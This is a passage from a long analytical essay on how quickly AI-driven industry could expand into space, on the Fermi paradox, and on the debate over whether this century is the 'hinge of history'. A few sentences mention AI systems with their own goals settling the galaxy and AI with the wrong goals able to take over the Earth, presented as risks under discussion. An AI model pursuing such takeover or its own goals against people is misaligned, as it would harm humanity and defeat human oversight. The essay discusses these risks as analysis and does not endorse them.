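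Nearly all the delay in this plan comes from the assumed five years of processing, since a square metre of collector generates enough energy to replace itself in under three days. Going from one square kilometre to a full swarm takes 55 doublings, or one every eight months over about 36 years, which allows for placing the last batch. The listed assumptions don't account for building the mines, furnaces and mass drivers, which would have to multiply just as fast.

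*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) simulates building a swarm from Mars, where the mass drivers can launch only a limited number of satellites at a time. If the builders use 30 per cent of the swarm's power to expand it, exponential growth begins only after 115 years. If they use 99 per cent, the swarm supplies 10 to 100 terawatts after about 45 years. Even 100 terawatts is about a trillionth of what Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would supply.

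Heat is a worse problem. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that cooling Mercury's core might be difficult but give no numbers. Lifting all of the planet's material into space takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If the mass drivers waste a tenth of that as heat, and most of the lifting happens in four years, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 4,000 °C to radiate the heat away, far above iron's melting point of about 1,540 °C. Keeping the surface at 700 °C would stretch the job to some 1,500 years. Engineers could do better with radiators much larger than the planet, or by mining asteroids, which have far more surface per tonne, but 31 years looks too short for Mercury.

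### Six hours of sunlight

In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, the completed swarm launches probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds more machines there. They assume the replicator weighs 30 grams, partly because an acorn of about one gram can grow into an oak tree. Fixed launchers at the swarm accelerate the probe, but it has to carry its own fuel for braking, which makes up nearly all of its mass. The table lists the options, including how long the swarm would have to devote its entire output to launching.

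| Braking rocket | Mass at launch | Speed, as a share of light's | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The 500-tonne figure comes from a self-copying probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980, using cautious assumptions. The "six hours" of the title depends on shrinking Freitas's replicator about 17 million times. Without that reduction, the launch would still take only a few thousand years, which is short compared with flights lasting up to billions of years.

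Armstrong and Sandberg consider two other assumptions the weakest. One is rocket efficiency, because a small loss of efficiency multiplies the fuel needed. The other is the amount of dust between galaxies. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the force of a grenade. If there were ten times as much of the larger dust as they assume, probes would struggle to get beyond our small group of galaxies.

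### Robots at home

More recently, researchers have studied how fast machines could multiply on Earth, starting from existing factories, a process they call an industrial explosion. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. It lists races to grab resources in space among the likely consequences.

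The most detailed estimates are by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others. It assumes that robots and AI do all the work using 2017 production methods and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Under these assumptions, physical output doubles about once a year. By contrast, Americans today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them.

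Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, though it stays well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Growth would be slower in the early years because there would be few robots. Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years and the next to take two more.

Binder then asks, in *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, how much faster better technology could make this. His limit comes from energy payback, the time a power source takes to generate the energy used to make it. If a solar panel's payback time is ten days, the number of panels cannot double in less than seven days, even if everything else takes no energy to make. He sketches a thin plastic film panel that lasts a year, and the power lines, batteries and factories to go with it. Energy production could then double in ten days to a month.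 Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*.

Binder says that robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains, could be tighter limits than energy. When a reader pressed him on chip production in the comments on *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, he replied that chips are too small a share of the necessary machinery to hold the rest back, but the reader was not convinced. Current production is far below any of these rates. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot output doubles about every three years, and that a shortage of high-precision gears caps humanoid robots at about 500,000 a year.

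Binder's figures are upper limits. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him about them in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and the person who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analyses show such an explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, although limits this high do rule out the claim that physical production could never grow much faster than it does now.

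The estimates also suggest why fast growth on Earth would lead to expansion into space. Covering all the world's land with Binder's panels would yield about 6,000 terawatts, some 330 times what the world uses now, or about eight doublings. An economy that doubled every year would run out of land in under a decade, and any further growth in solar power would have to happen off the planet.

### How far anything could get by 2100

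Light takes over four years to reach the nearest star and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, and nothing can travel faster. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) uses an estimate of how densely stars are packed near the Sun. By that estimate, a signal that left Earth today would pass about 7,000 of the galaxy's roughly 250 billion stars by the end of 2100.

Probes would be slower. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of light speed. Launching it would take about as much energy as a large nuclear reactor generates in half a day, but the probe would need more than 400 years to reach the nearest star and about ten million to cross the galaxy. So industry could grow within the solar system this century, and the first probes could leave it. One or two might reach another star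 by 2100 if somebody launched them at half the speed of light well before 2090.

### From an AI date to a space date

Nearly all the fast calculations assume machines that can run mines and factories without people, so a date for space expansion depends on a date for AI. The chance of expansion by 2100 is a sum over every year *a* in which AI might arrive:

P(expansion by 2100) = Σ P(AI arrives in year *a*) × P(the remaining steps take at most 2100 − *a* years)

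The remaining steps include building enough robots, landing a seed somewhere with usable rock, and making it produce its own parts. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that almost nobody has worked out how long these steps would take, even with very capable AI. It quotes Cotra, who thinks superhuman AI agents would likely develop near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Forecasters on Metaculus expect much slower progress. A question by will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?*, stood at 0.3 per cent in November 2025, with 46 forecasters.

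The AI part of the sum can come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which answered questions about AGI. Expansion here means a self-growing industry off Earth. The table shows how much each period adds if the remaining steps take 10 years or 50.

| AI arrives | Chance | Adds, with a 10-year lag | Adds, with a 50-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| 2040–2050 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
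| 2051–2065 | 20% | 20 | 0 |
| 2066–2100 | 20% | 14 | 0 |
| Later or never | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| **Expansion by 2100** | | **74%** | **40%** |

With the short lag, it hardly matters whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2060, but with the long lag, any arrival after 2050 would push large-scale space expansion past 2100. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI researchers better than any human in 2027. That would leave some 70 years, so on their forecast, whether expansion happens this century depends almost entirely on the lag.

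Capturing 1 per cent of sunlight is much harder. Even with a one-year doubling time, the seed would have to land by about 2049. If it lands ten years after AI arrives, AI has to arrive by 2039, and the chance of success is 20 per cent. With a ten-year doubling time, the chance is zero.

These figures are too high, because they assume that nobody stops the expansion and that it works. Binder argues that a ban on robot factories would fail because some country would always allow them and grow rich. This argument is weaker for space, because few countries and companies can launch heavy cargo, everybody can see them do it, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorise their companies' activities there. If there is an even chance that governments choose to wait or that some step proves too hard, the totals fall to 37 and 20 per cent. However, companies already want to take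 the early steps. Ivliev reports that SpaceX unveiled a satellite for orbital data centres in June 2026 and talks of one day making solar panels on the Moon and launching satellites from there with a mass driver. These are ambitions, and the company's predicted dates for Mars have been unreliable.

### The silence of the sky

If expansion is so easy, another civilisation should have reached us by now. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, and Armstrong and Sandberg's results make it worse. Even at half the speed of light, probes that set out two billion years ago could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies. Either hardly any civilisations arose in those galaxies, or they all chose not to come, or expansion is much harder than the calculations suggest. The last explanation would be evidence for late dates. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) offers a version of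 it, in which civilisations cannot sustain exponential growth.

Sandberg later co-wrote the best-known reply, *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which attributes the paradox to multiplying best guesses. In its toy example, nine factors are multiplied to give the chance that a star has a civilisation, and each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying nine averages of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or an average of 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which makes an empty galaxy almost impossible. But when the calculation uses the full range for each factor, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few factors near zero can make civilisations extremely rare.

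The real uncertainty is far greater, since nobody knows how often life begins. Using their own estimates, Sandberg and his co-authors find a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe before they account for the absence of alien settlers, and as much as 85 per cent afterwards. Nearly all of the adjustment is to their estimate of how often life begins, and very little is to how long civilisations last. They conclude that the absence of alien settlers is only very weak evidence that interstellar travel is impossible.

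"Very weak" is a slight understatement. A universe with nobody else in it is certain to look empty, so the rise from 38 to 85 per cent implies about a 45 per cent chance of seeing no settlers if settlement is possible (0.38 ÷ 0.85). If settlement is impossible, seeing none is certain. Someone who started at even odds that settlement is possible should therefore lower that probability to about 31 per cent. That is a real reduction, but it leaves easy expansion quite plausible. The reduction would be much larger if astronomers found that life begins easily.

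The lack of radio signals matters less. In Spahn and Teufl's model, the median chance that we would have received a signal in 65 years of listening is under 6 per cent if other planets take as long as Earth did to produce a technological civilisation.

All of this concerns travel between stars. Armstrong and Sandberg admit that we would be unlikely to notice a single Dyson swarm in a distant galaxy. Other civilisations could have filled their own solar systems with machines and never left, and the sky would look much as it does. The lack of any sign of them is therefore very weak evidence about growth within one solar system, which is nearly all the expansion that could happen before 2100.

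## The argument from low priors against a pivotal century

If nobody else has settled the stars, whether anyone ever does may depend on what people do in the next few centuries. The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that if people act wisely, humanity will survive its most dangerous period and can then spread through the galaxy.

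Parfit mostly asserted the claim. Others argue that it is true because humanity can now destroy itself, or because the first superintelligent AI will fix the values that govern the future. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2020) looked for a way to judge the claim without settling those questions, and concluded that it is quite unlikely to be true. If he is right, people should be suspicious of any timeline that puts the decisive event in history within their lifetimes.

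### What makes a time influential

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as how much expected good a person does by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. Expected good is the total value of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Direct spending excludes investment, which for him means both saving money and recruiting people who will do good later.

Influence in this sense depends on what someone could do, whether or not they do it. A person who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, would have been highly influential even if they had kept quiet. It also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer may have had a chance to change the whole human future, but he had little influence because he had no way of knowing it.

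The definition is meant to help people decide whether to give now or invest and give later. Money that earns 5 per cent a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a donor with $1,000 has to ask whether she can do more good with it today than her successors could do with $17 million. The world economy will probably grow too, but if the return is one percentage point above economic growth, the fund's share of the economy still rises sevenfold. The calculation assumes that the fund survives for two centuries and that its managers keep to her aims. Even so, she needs a good reason to give now, and living at an unusually influential time would be one.

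Parfit said that the next few centuries matter most. MacAskill tests a stronger claim, that people alive today are among the most influential, say the top million, of the astronomical number who will ever live. The difference matters because a donor who learned that the crucial time was 300 years away would have a reason to save.

### The base-rate argument

The first of MacAskill's two arguments has four steps:

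1. Before looking at the evidence, a person should reason as if she were a random draw from everyone who will ever live. Her chance of being among the *m* people with the most of any quality, out of *n* people, is then *m*/*n*.
2. If humanity survives the next few centuries, *n* is probably enormous.
3. So the prior chance that people alive today are among the most influential ever is tiny.
4. The evidence that they are is too weak to overcome such a low prior.

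The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the rule in the first step the self-sampling assumption. It gives sensible answers for ordinary qualities. For example, someone in Scotland who knows nothing about her sense of humour should put her chance of being among the 100 funniest people there at 100 in 5.4 million.

Earth will probably stay habitable for about a billion years. At a billion people per century, 10,000 trillion people would live here in that time. Settling one in a thousand of the galaxy's stars on the same scale would raise the total to a trillion trillion. A randomly chosen person would then have a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

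A more modest version of the argument counts centuries. If humanity lasts another million years, there are 10,000 centuries to come, and the prior chance that this one is the most influential is 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999. Raising that chance to 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, requires evidence that is 9,999 ÷ 9, or about 1,111, times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

MacAskill compares this with evidence in science. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a multiplier of around 3, and statisticians call a multiplier of 100 decisive. Even decisive evidence would raise a prior of 1 in 10,000 to only about 1 per cent. He doubts that informal arguments about AI or extinction, which in his view rest on neither data nor well-understood mechanisms, can provide stronger evidence than a good trial.

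He also thinks that anyone who concludes that they live at the hinge of history should doubt their reasoning. If somebody shuffles a pack of cards and deals it in perfect order, the shuffle was probably fake. Similarly, hinges are rare and people often misjudge their own importance, so a mistake is the more likely explanation. Li Si, an adviser to the Chinese state of Qin, urged its ruler to conquer his rivals because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin later unified China, but few people would now call that the most important moment in history.

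MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), an earlier version of the argument, estimates how much such evidence should count. If people in just one of the past hundred centuries had strong-seeming evidence that they lived at the most influential time, then such evidence should multiply the odds by at most 100. He thinks one century is a conservative count, given the founding of the great religions, the Reformation, the Industrial Revolution and the world wars.

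This is a better measure than the comparison with trials. Everyday evidence can be extremely strong, as when a woman checks her lottery ticket against the winning numbers and overcomes odds of millions to one in a few seconds. Arguments about the hinge of history are weaker because similar ones might have persuaded people in many centuries. But the count of one in a hundred is a guess, and the evidence today is more specific than a feeling that everything is at stake. It includes machines that can write working programs, which people in the Reformation did not have. MacAskill's complaint about missing data is also out of date on the arrival of AI, though it still applies to whether that arrival would settle the rest of history.

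A donor cannot count on passing money a million years ahead, so perhaps she should compare this century only with those her money can reach. If that means the next thousand years, there are ten centuries, and the prior that this one is the most pivotal is 10 per cent. MacAskill accepts that this narrower claim is much more plausible, but replies that the best reasons for thinking the present is special apply about equally to the next few centuries, so they don't single out ours.

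### Which question has the low prior?

Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that the argument addresses a different claim from Parfit's. For Parfit, the hinge of history is the time when reducing the risk of extinction is most urgent. MacAskill's claim includes the assumption that humanity will last a very long time, so anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to reduce that risk.

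Mogensen's remedy is to assume only that the expected number of future people is enormous, and the low prior then disappears. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this century is the last and a 90 per cent chance that 10,000 centuries remain, counting this one. The expected number is about 9,000, so it is tempting to put the chance that this is the most influential at 1 in 9,000. But the sampling rule has to be applied to each case separately and the results averaged:

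0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/10,000 ≈ 0.1

The chance is 10 per cent, about 900 times higher. In general, the prior is the expected value of 1/*N*, not 1 divided by the expected value of *N*.

Nearly all of that 10 per cent comes from the case in which no later centuries exist, which makes this century the most influential by default. MacAskill made this mistake in his 2019 post and corrected it the next year. He now asks how likely it is that people today are among the most influential and also have a vast future ahead of them. In the example, the chance that both are true for this century is 0.009 per cent, so the prior is still low for this narrower question.

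MacAskill says that his argument therefore implies nothing about the risk of extinction this century, since the risk could stay high for many centuries, or nobody might be able to reduce it. That is correct, but many people believe that extinction this century is a real danger, that people can do a lot to reduce it, and that a long, safe future follows if humanity survives. If all three beliefs are true and humanity does survive, people today are almost certainly among the most influential ever, so a very low prior on being that influential is also a very low prior on the three beliefs together. Toby Ord, commenting on the 2019 post, thinks this proves too much, because it leaves almost no chance of extinction or a permanent lock-in of values next century even after looking at the evidence. It does seem odd that someone could learn how dangerous engineered viruses are by estimating how many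 people might live in other galaxies.

### Should early centuries get a higher prior?

Ord mainly objects to the use of a uniform prior. Extinction and the permanent fixing of humanity's values can each happen only once. An early occurrence rules out a later one, so earlier centuries should get more of the probability. He models this with Laplace's rule of succession, treating each century as a trial.

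*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If no pivotal event has happened yet, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of one this century at 1 in 2,002. Ord thinks it is better to count lives than centuries, because most people who have ever lived did so recently. About a twentieth of them are alive now. If all past lives count as 20 trials and the coming century as one more, the chance is 1 in 22, or roughly 5 per cent. He prefers a variant of Laplace's rule that halves these figures.

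MacAskill objects that, under the same rule, the first person who ever lived should have given herself a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. He also objects that the rule's probabilities don't add up to 1. If there will only ever be three people, it gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the most influential, a total of 3/4. His third objection is that the answer depends on when the count starts. This century's chance is 22 per cent if the count starts at the Industrial Revolution, two and a half centuries ago, and about 1 in 2 million if it starts with the first mammals.

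Ord answers that he would use the rule only where one event prevents later ones, or where nobody knows how many people there will be. This deals with the example of strength, but the starting date remains a problem. He also admits that his prior has a weakness the uniform prior does not, because, counted in centuries, it gave the event only a 1 in 2,001 chance of not having happened by now.

That admission matters to anyone who wants to compromise between the two priors. Suppose someone at the start of human history gives equal weight to the uniform prior and to Ord's, counted in lives. Under Ord's prior, the chance that history would get this far without the event was 1 in 21, while under the uniform prior it was almost certain. By now the weight on Ord's prior should have fallen from 50 per cent to under 5 per cent. The table shows the chance for this century under each prior, and how strong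 the evidence has to be to raise it to 10 per cent.

| Prior | Chance for this century | Multiplier needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 10,000 centuries | 0.01% | 1,111 |
| Early-weighted, counted in centuries | 0.05% | 222 |
| Early-weighted, counted in lives | 4.5% | 2.3 |
| Equal mixture of the first and third, updated on history so far | 0.2% | 51 |

Depending on the prior, the required evidence ranges from less than one ordinary trial provides to far more than statisticians call decisive. Ord is therefore right that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior, but his own prior is no safer than MacAskill's. The mixture is the most reasonable of the four priors, since nobody has a strong argument for either of the priors it combines, and good evidence could meet the standard it sets.

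Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks it is improbable that we live so early, but that once we accept this, it is not very surprising that we are influential too. A participant in *The outside-view argument (in response to your first argument)*, an online discussion of his objection, explains why with an example. If 10¹⁰⁰ people will ever live, the chance that a random one of them is among the 10 billion most influential is 1 in 10⁹⁰, and the chance that a random one is among the earliest 100 billion, as we seem to be, is 1 in 10⁸⁹. The first chance is one tenth of the second, so if half of the most influential people live that early, an early person has a 5 per cent chance of being one of them.

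MacAskill agreed with the calculation and called our earliness a "dramatic update" in favour of influence, though a smaller one than Ord's prior implies. So the argument now rests on what share of the most influential people live early, rather than on the astronomical numbers, and he thinks the growth of knowledge favours later people.

### The doomsday argument

If living this early is improbable, the sampling rule might also be a reason to doubt that we are early. This is the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of births that humanity will probably die out soon. Gott's estimate of how long spaceflight will last uses similar reasoning.

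An earlier paper, *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen 2019), works through an example. Suppose that either 100 billion or 100 trillion people will ever live, and that the ordinary evidence gives the larger total a probability of 95 per cent, or odds of 19 to 1. Roughly 60 billion people were born before us. A random person is 1,000 times as likely to have that exact place in the birth order if the total is 100 billion as if it is 100 trillion. Taking our place into account therefore lowers the odds on the larger total from 19 to 1 to 0.019 to 1, and raises the chance of an early end from 5 to 98 per cent.

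Hardly anyone accepts this, and MacAskill avoids it by adding a second rule, the self-indication assumption. Under this rule, a person should favour worlds with more people, since those worlds had more chances of containing her. In the example, the rule multiplies the odds on the larger total by 1,000, which exactly cancels the shift. MacAskill says his own argument still holds with this rule added, because however many people there will be, someone can still ask how likely she is to be among the most influential.

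The second rule also has a strange consequence. Bostrom imagines two physical theories that fit all the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Under the rule, the theory with more observers is almost certainly true, so physicists don't need to run an experiment to decide between them.

Mogensen also argues that the second rule cannot block a version of the doomsday argument based on importance. Suppose that 10 billion people live through the dangerous period and nobody after them will matter as much. The chance that a random person is one of those 10 billion is again 1,000 times as high if humanity ends early. On his analysis, anyone who knows only that she is here now has already counted the boost from the second rule and cannot count it again, so the chance of an early end again rises to 98 per cent.

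He leans, without being sure, towards the view that we have almost no power over the long-run future. If so, we are not especially important and the argument does not apply. MacAskill would spread his doubts across more possibilities. We may be powerless, too ignorant to choose well, wrong about what is valuable, or living in a simulation run to study this period.

Carl Shulman, whom MacAskill credits as a major influence on his paper, thinks this line of reasoning is a distraction. Bacteria have outnumbered people on Earth by a factor of more than 10²⁴, so a random organism would almost never be human. We don't need to explain why we are human before thinking about AI or biological weapons, because we already know that we are. He says we likewise don't need to explain why we are not among the people who may one day live around other stars. This seems the best reply to the most extreme priors.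 A rule that yields absurd conclusions unless its users choose the right population, and sometimes add a second rule, is weak support for a prior of one in a million trillion.

### The inductive argument

MacAskill's other argument does not depend on sampling. It has two premises:

1. The influence of comparable people has increased over time, mostly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown.
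2. Knowledge and opportunities will continue to grow.

He concludes that we should expect the people to whom we can pass our resources to be more influential than we are.

To support the first premise, MacAskill considers a well-educated European in 1600. Such a person believed that witches could summon storms and that werewolves lived in Belgium. They knew nothing of the risk from asteroids and could have done nothing about it. They also thought slavery was natural and torture was a fit punishment for heretics. MacAskill would much rather this person had left money to us than tried to improve the distant future directly.

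MacAskill thinks the same holds for more recent dates, though less clearly. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers did little serious work on the value of future lives before Parfit's 1984 book. Some questions, such as how to weigh tiny chances of enormous benefits, are still open, so our successors will probably see gaps in our thinking too. A donor who thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of spending her money well, and that someone later has an 80 per cent chance, should pass the money on to that person. MacAskill does not think she should wait for ever, because learning will eventually slow down and each delay leaves less of the future to improve.

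Mogensen points out that the argument from rising influence is in tension with the argument from low priors. If influence has always risen, this century is the most influential so far, and the sampling rule makes that improbable too. With about 2,000 centuries behind us, the prior would be around 1 in 2,000. If MacAskill uses the rule to doubt that this century is more influential than all later ones, he must also apply it to his own claim that this century is more influential than all earlier ones.

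Any rise in influence over time is also surprising, because earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse. MacAskill's definition allows it by counting much of what earlier people did for us as investment rather than direct influence. Mogensen thinks the boundary between the two is unclear. Recruiting people who want to do good counts as investment, yet MacAskill treats shaping the values of a religion in 1600 as a possible case of direct influence. If investment meant spending for the sake of the distant future, nearly everything done by someone with MacAskill's aims would count as investment, and the choice between giving now and later would disappear.

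Even a clear boundary would not make the trend a reason to wait. A donor needs to know whether spending now does more good than investing now. If the two have always done equal amounts of good, and both do more now than they did in 1600, the trend gives her no reason to prefer either.

A commenter on the 2019 post raises a more practical difficulty. Later people know more, but more people are also working on the same problems. The campaign to eradicate smallpox did far more good for its cost than today's global health programmes, which work in a more crowded field. Similarly, a person who helps to found a field such as AI safety does more than one who later makes it 1 per cent larger. If everybody has good values and knows how to improve the world, one more well-informed donor adds little.

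The argument is still convincing for 1600, when hardly anyone could have known what to do, but it is much weaker for the next few decades. Both knowledge and the number of people who act on it have grown since 1990, and MacAskill has no measure of which effect is larger.

### Unusually influential, but not the most

MacAskill agrees that the present is unusual. Humanity lives on one planet, so a single disaster could reach everyone, and a person can communicate with almost anyone else immediately. The world economy is tiny compared with that of a civilisation spread over many stars, so a given sum is a larger share of the total. But he thinks these conditions may last for thousands of years. Even a civilisation that filled the solar system could exchange messages within hours, and settling another planet would do little to protect people from the danger that worries him most, a hostile superintelligence.

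He considers the speed of economic growth the best evidence for the hinge claim. If the economy grew at 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth must slow long before then. New technologies, including dangerous ones, appear fastest while growth is fast. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should think there is at least a 10 per cent chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that gives this century a 0.1 per cent chance of being the most influential.

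In his 2019 post, MacAskill put the chance that this century is the most influential ever at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and called the figures very made-up and unstable. His prior there was 1 in 100,000, so he had let informal considerations about growth and our place in history multiply the odds by 100 to 1,000. Such a large update is hard to reconcile with his doubt that arguments about AI could be much stronger evidence than a single trial. He also thought that even a 0.1 per cent chance might justify spending significant resources as if the claim were true, because so much would be at stake.

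By 2025 he had changed his mind about much of this. In an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. He had been informally comparing predictions based on the outside and inside views, and found that the inside view had done better on the spread of the coronavirus, the date of the vaccine, the growth of solar power and progress in AI. He had also come to think that the next five to ten years are special, because investment in AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once.

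The comparison is weak evidence by itself, because he kept no formal score and may remember the successes best. But AI results since then have followed the same pattern, and the superforecasters, who he said did not share his new view, have moved their dates earlier. None of these cases tests whether a period is the most influential in history. MacAskill did not identify a mistake in the sampling argument. He had decided that detailed evidence about AI deserved far more weight against a low prior than he had given it.

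## What arrival dates imply about this century's importance

In 2025, MacAskill came to accept detailed evidence about AI. In 2021, while he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky had already used such evidence to argue for this century's importance. He published the argument on his blog, Cold Takes, as *The "most important century" blog post series*.

Karnofsky expects AI that can do all the work people now do to advance science and technology, which he calls PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). It would restart the feedback loop between output and ideas that falling birth rates broke, so a future that most people think is thousands of years away could begin within decades. That future might include digital people, conscious minds that run as software and can be copied. They, or AI systems with their own goals, could then settle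 the galaxy.

In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, he distinguishes two senses of "most important". In the weaker sense, humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events. In the stronger sense, whatever replaces them fixes its values across the galaxy for billions of years. If PASTA arrives this century, he gives the first at least a 50 per cent chance and the second at least 25 per cent. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he puts the chance of arrival at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Multiplying 50 and 25 per cent by two thirds gives about 33 and 17 per cent, which roughly matches his overall claim of 15 to 30 per cent.

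A critic complains in *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's most important century* that the claims are vague and seem to shift. The complaint is partly fair, since a reader who remembers only "15 to 30 per cent" does not know which sense the figure refers to. Karnofsky also relied heavily on reports by Cotra, Davidson and Roodman, who worked for the organisation he helped to run, so his series does not independently confirm their findings. He is married to a co-founder of Anthropic and later worked there.

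### Why present growth cannot last

One of Karnofsky's arguments does not depend on AI, and MacAskill uses a version of it too. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2 per cent a year for another 8,200 years. The base-10 logarithm of 1.02 is 0.0086, and 8,200 × 0.0086 is 70.5, so output would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times today's. A high estimate of the Milky Way's mass is 4.5 trillion Suns, or 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms if they are all hydrogen. Each atom in the galaxy would have to support about six economies the size of today's.

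Slower growth only postpones the problem. At 1 per cent a year, output would reach one present-day world economy per atom after about 16,000 years, and at 0.2 per cent, after about 80,000 years.

Some readers objected that growth need not use more matter, because people might come to value things more. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky replies by imagining that every atom in the galaxy is a person, and that each second of each person's life is worth as much as the world now produces in a year. At 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would exceed even this in about 9,150 years. His calculation uses ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this only lowers the figure to about 9,000 years. He says the argument does not prove such growth impossible, but asks why anyone would expect a trend a couple of centuries old to last another hundred centuries.

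So growth at today's rate has to end. It could end in an explosion that quickly reaches physical limits, in a collapse, or in a gradual slowdown. If the growth rate halved every century, the economy would level off at about 17 times its present size, and no generation would notice a turning point. Karnofsky includes stagnation among the possible endings but doesn't think it is the most likely, because growth sped up over most of history. Roodman and Garfinkel disagree about the ancient data behind that claim.

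Readers also told Karnofsky, in effect, that the subject could wait a few thousand years. He answers in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that he tries to see history as an observer billions of years old would, and that to such an observer our whole era is remarkable, including the eighty or so centuries after ours. Unless collapses interrupt growth, at most about 82 centuries, including ours, can grow as fast as this one. If the most important century must be one of those, and each is equally likely, this one has a 1.2 per cent chance. Raising that to his one in six takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about 16. He starts from a lower prior of about 1 in 1,000, which requires evidence that multiplies the odds by about 200.

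### The time of perils

Another argument for the importance of our time is that it is dangerous. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined many civilisations inventing technologies that could destroy them before learning to control those technologies. Some would set limits and pass safely through what he called the time of perils, and the rest would die. Parfit and Ord hold similar views. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe, one that kills everybody or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, at one in six by 2100.

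The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, begins with a model in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries like ours, and with a risk of 0.1 per cent it is worth nearly a thousand. If this century's risk, *r*, is cut by a fraction *f*, the chance of surviving rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving is worth *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century, so the gain is *f* × *v*, whatever the size of the risk. Removing all of this century's risk would add the value of just one century, because people would face the same risk again in the next.

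The result changes if the danger ends. The table gives the value, in centuries like ours, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20 per cent per century during the time of perils.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

So people who think the risk is high can claim that reducing it has enormous value only if they also expect it to fall very far soon. Thorstad thinks the reasons for expecting this are weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how that would happen or why it would cut the risk so much. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in this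 model, whereas people worried about extinction mostly blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend optimally, although each country would prefer that others pay.

Settling other planets would not make humanity much safer soon either. It would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000. The larger dangers are engineered diseases and AI with the wrong goals, and Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI able to take over the Earth. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning, but settling them is many millennia away.

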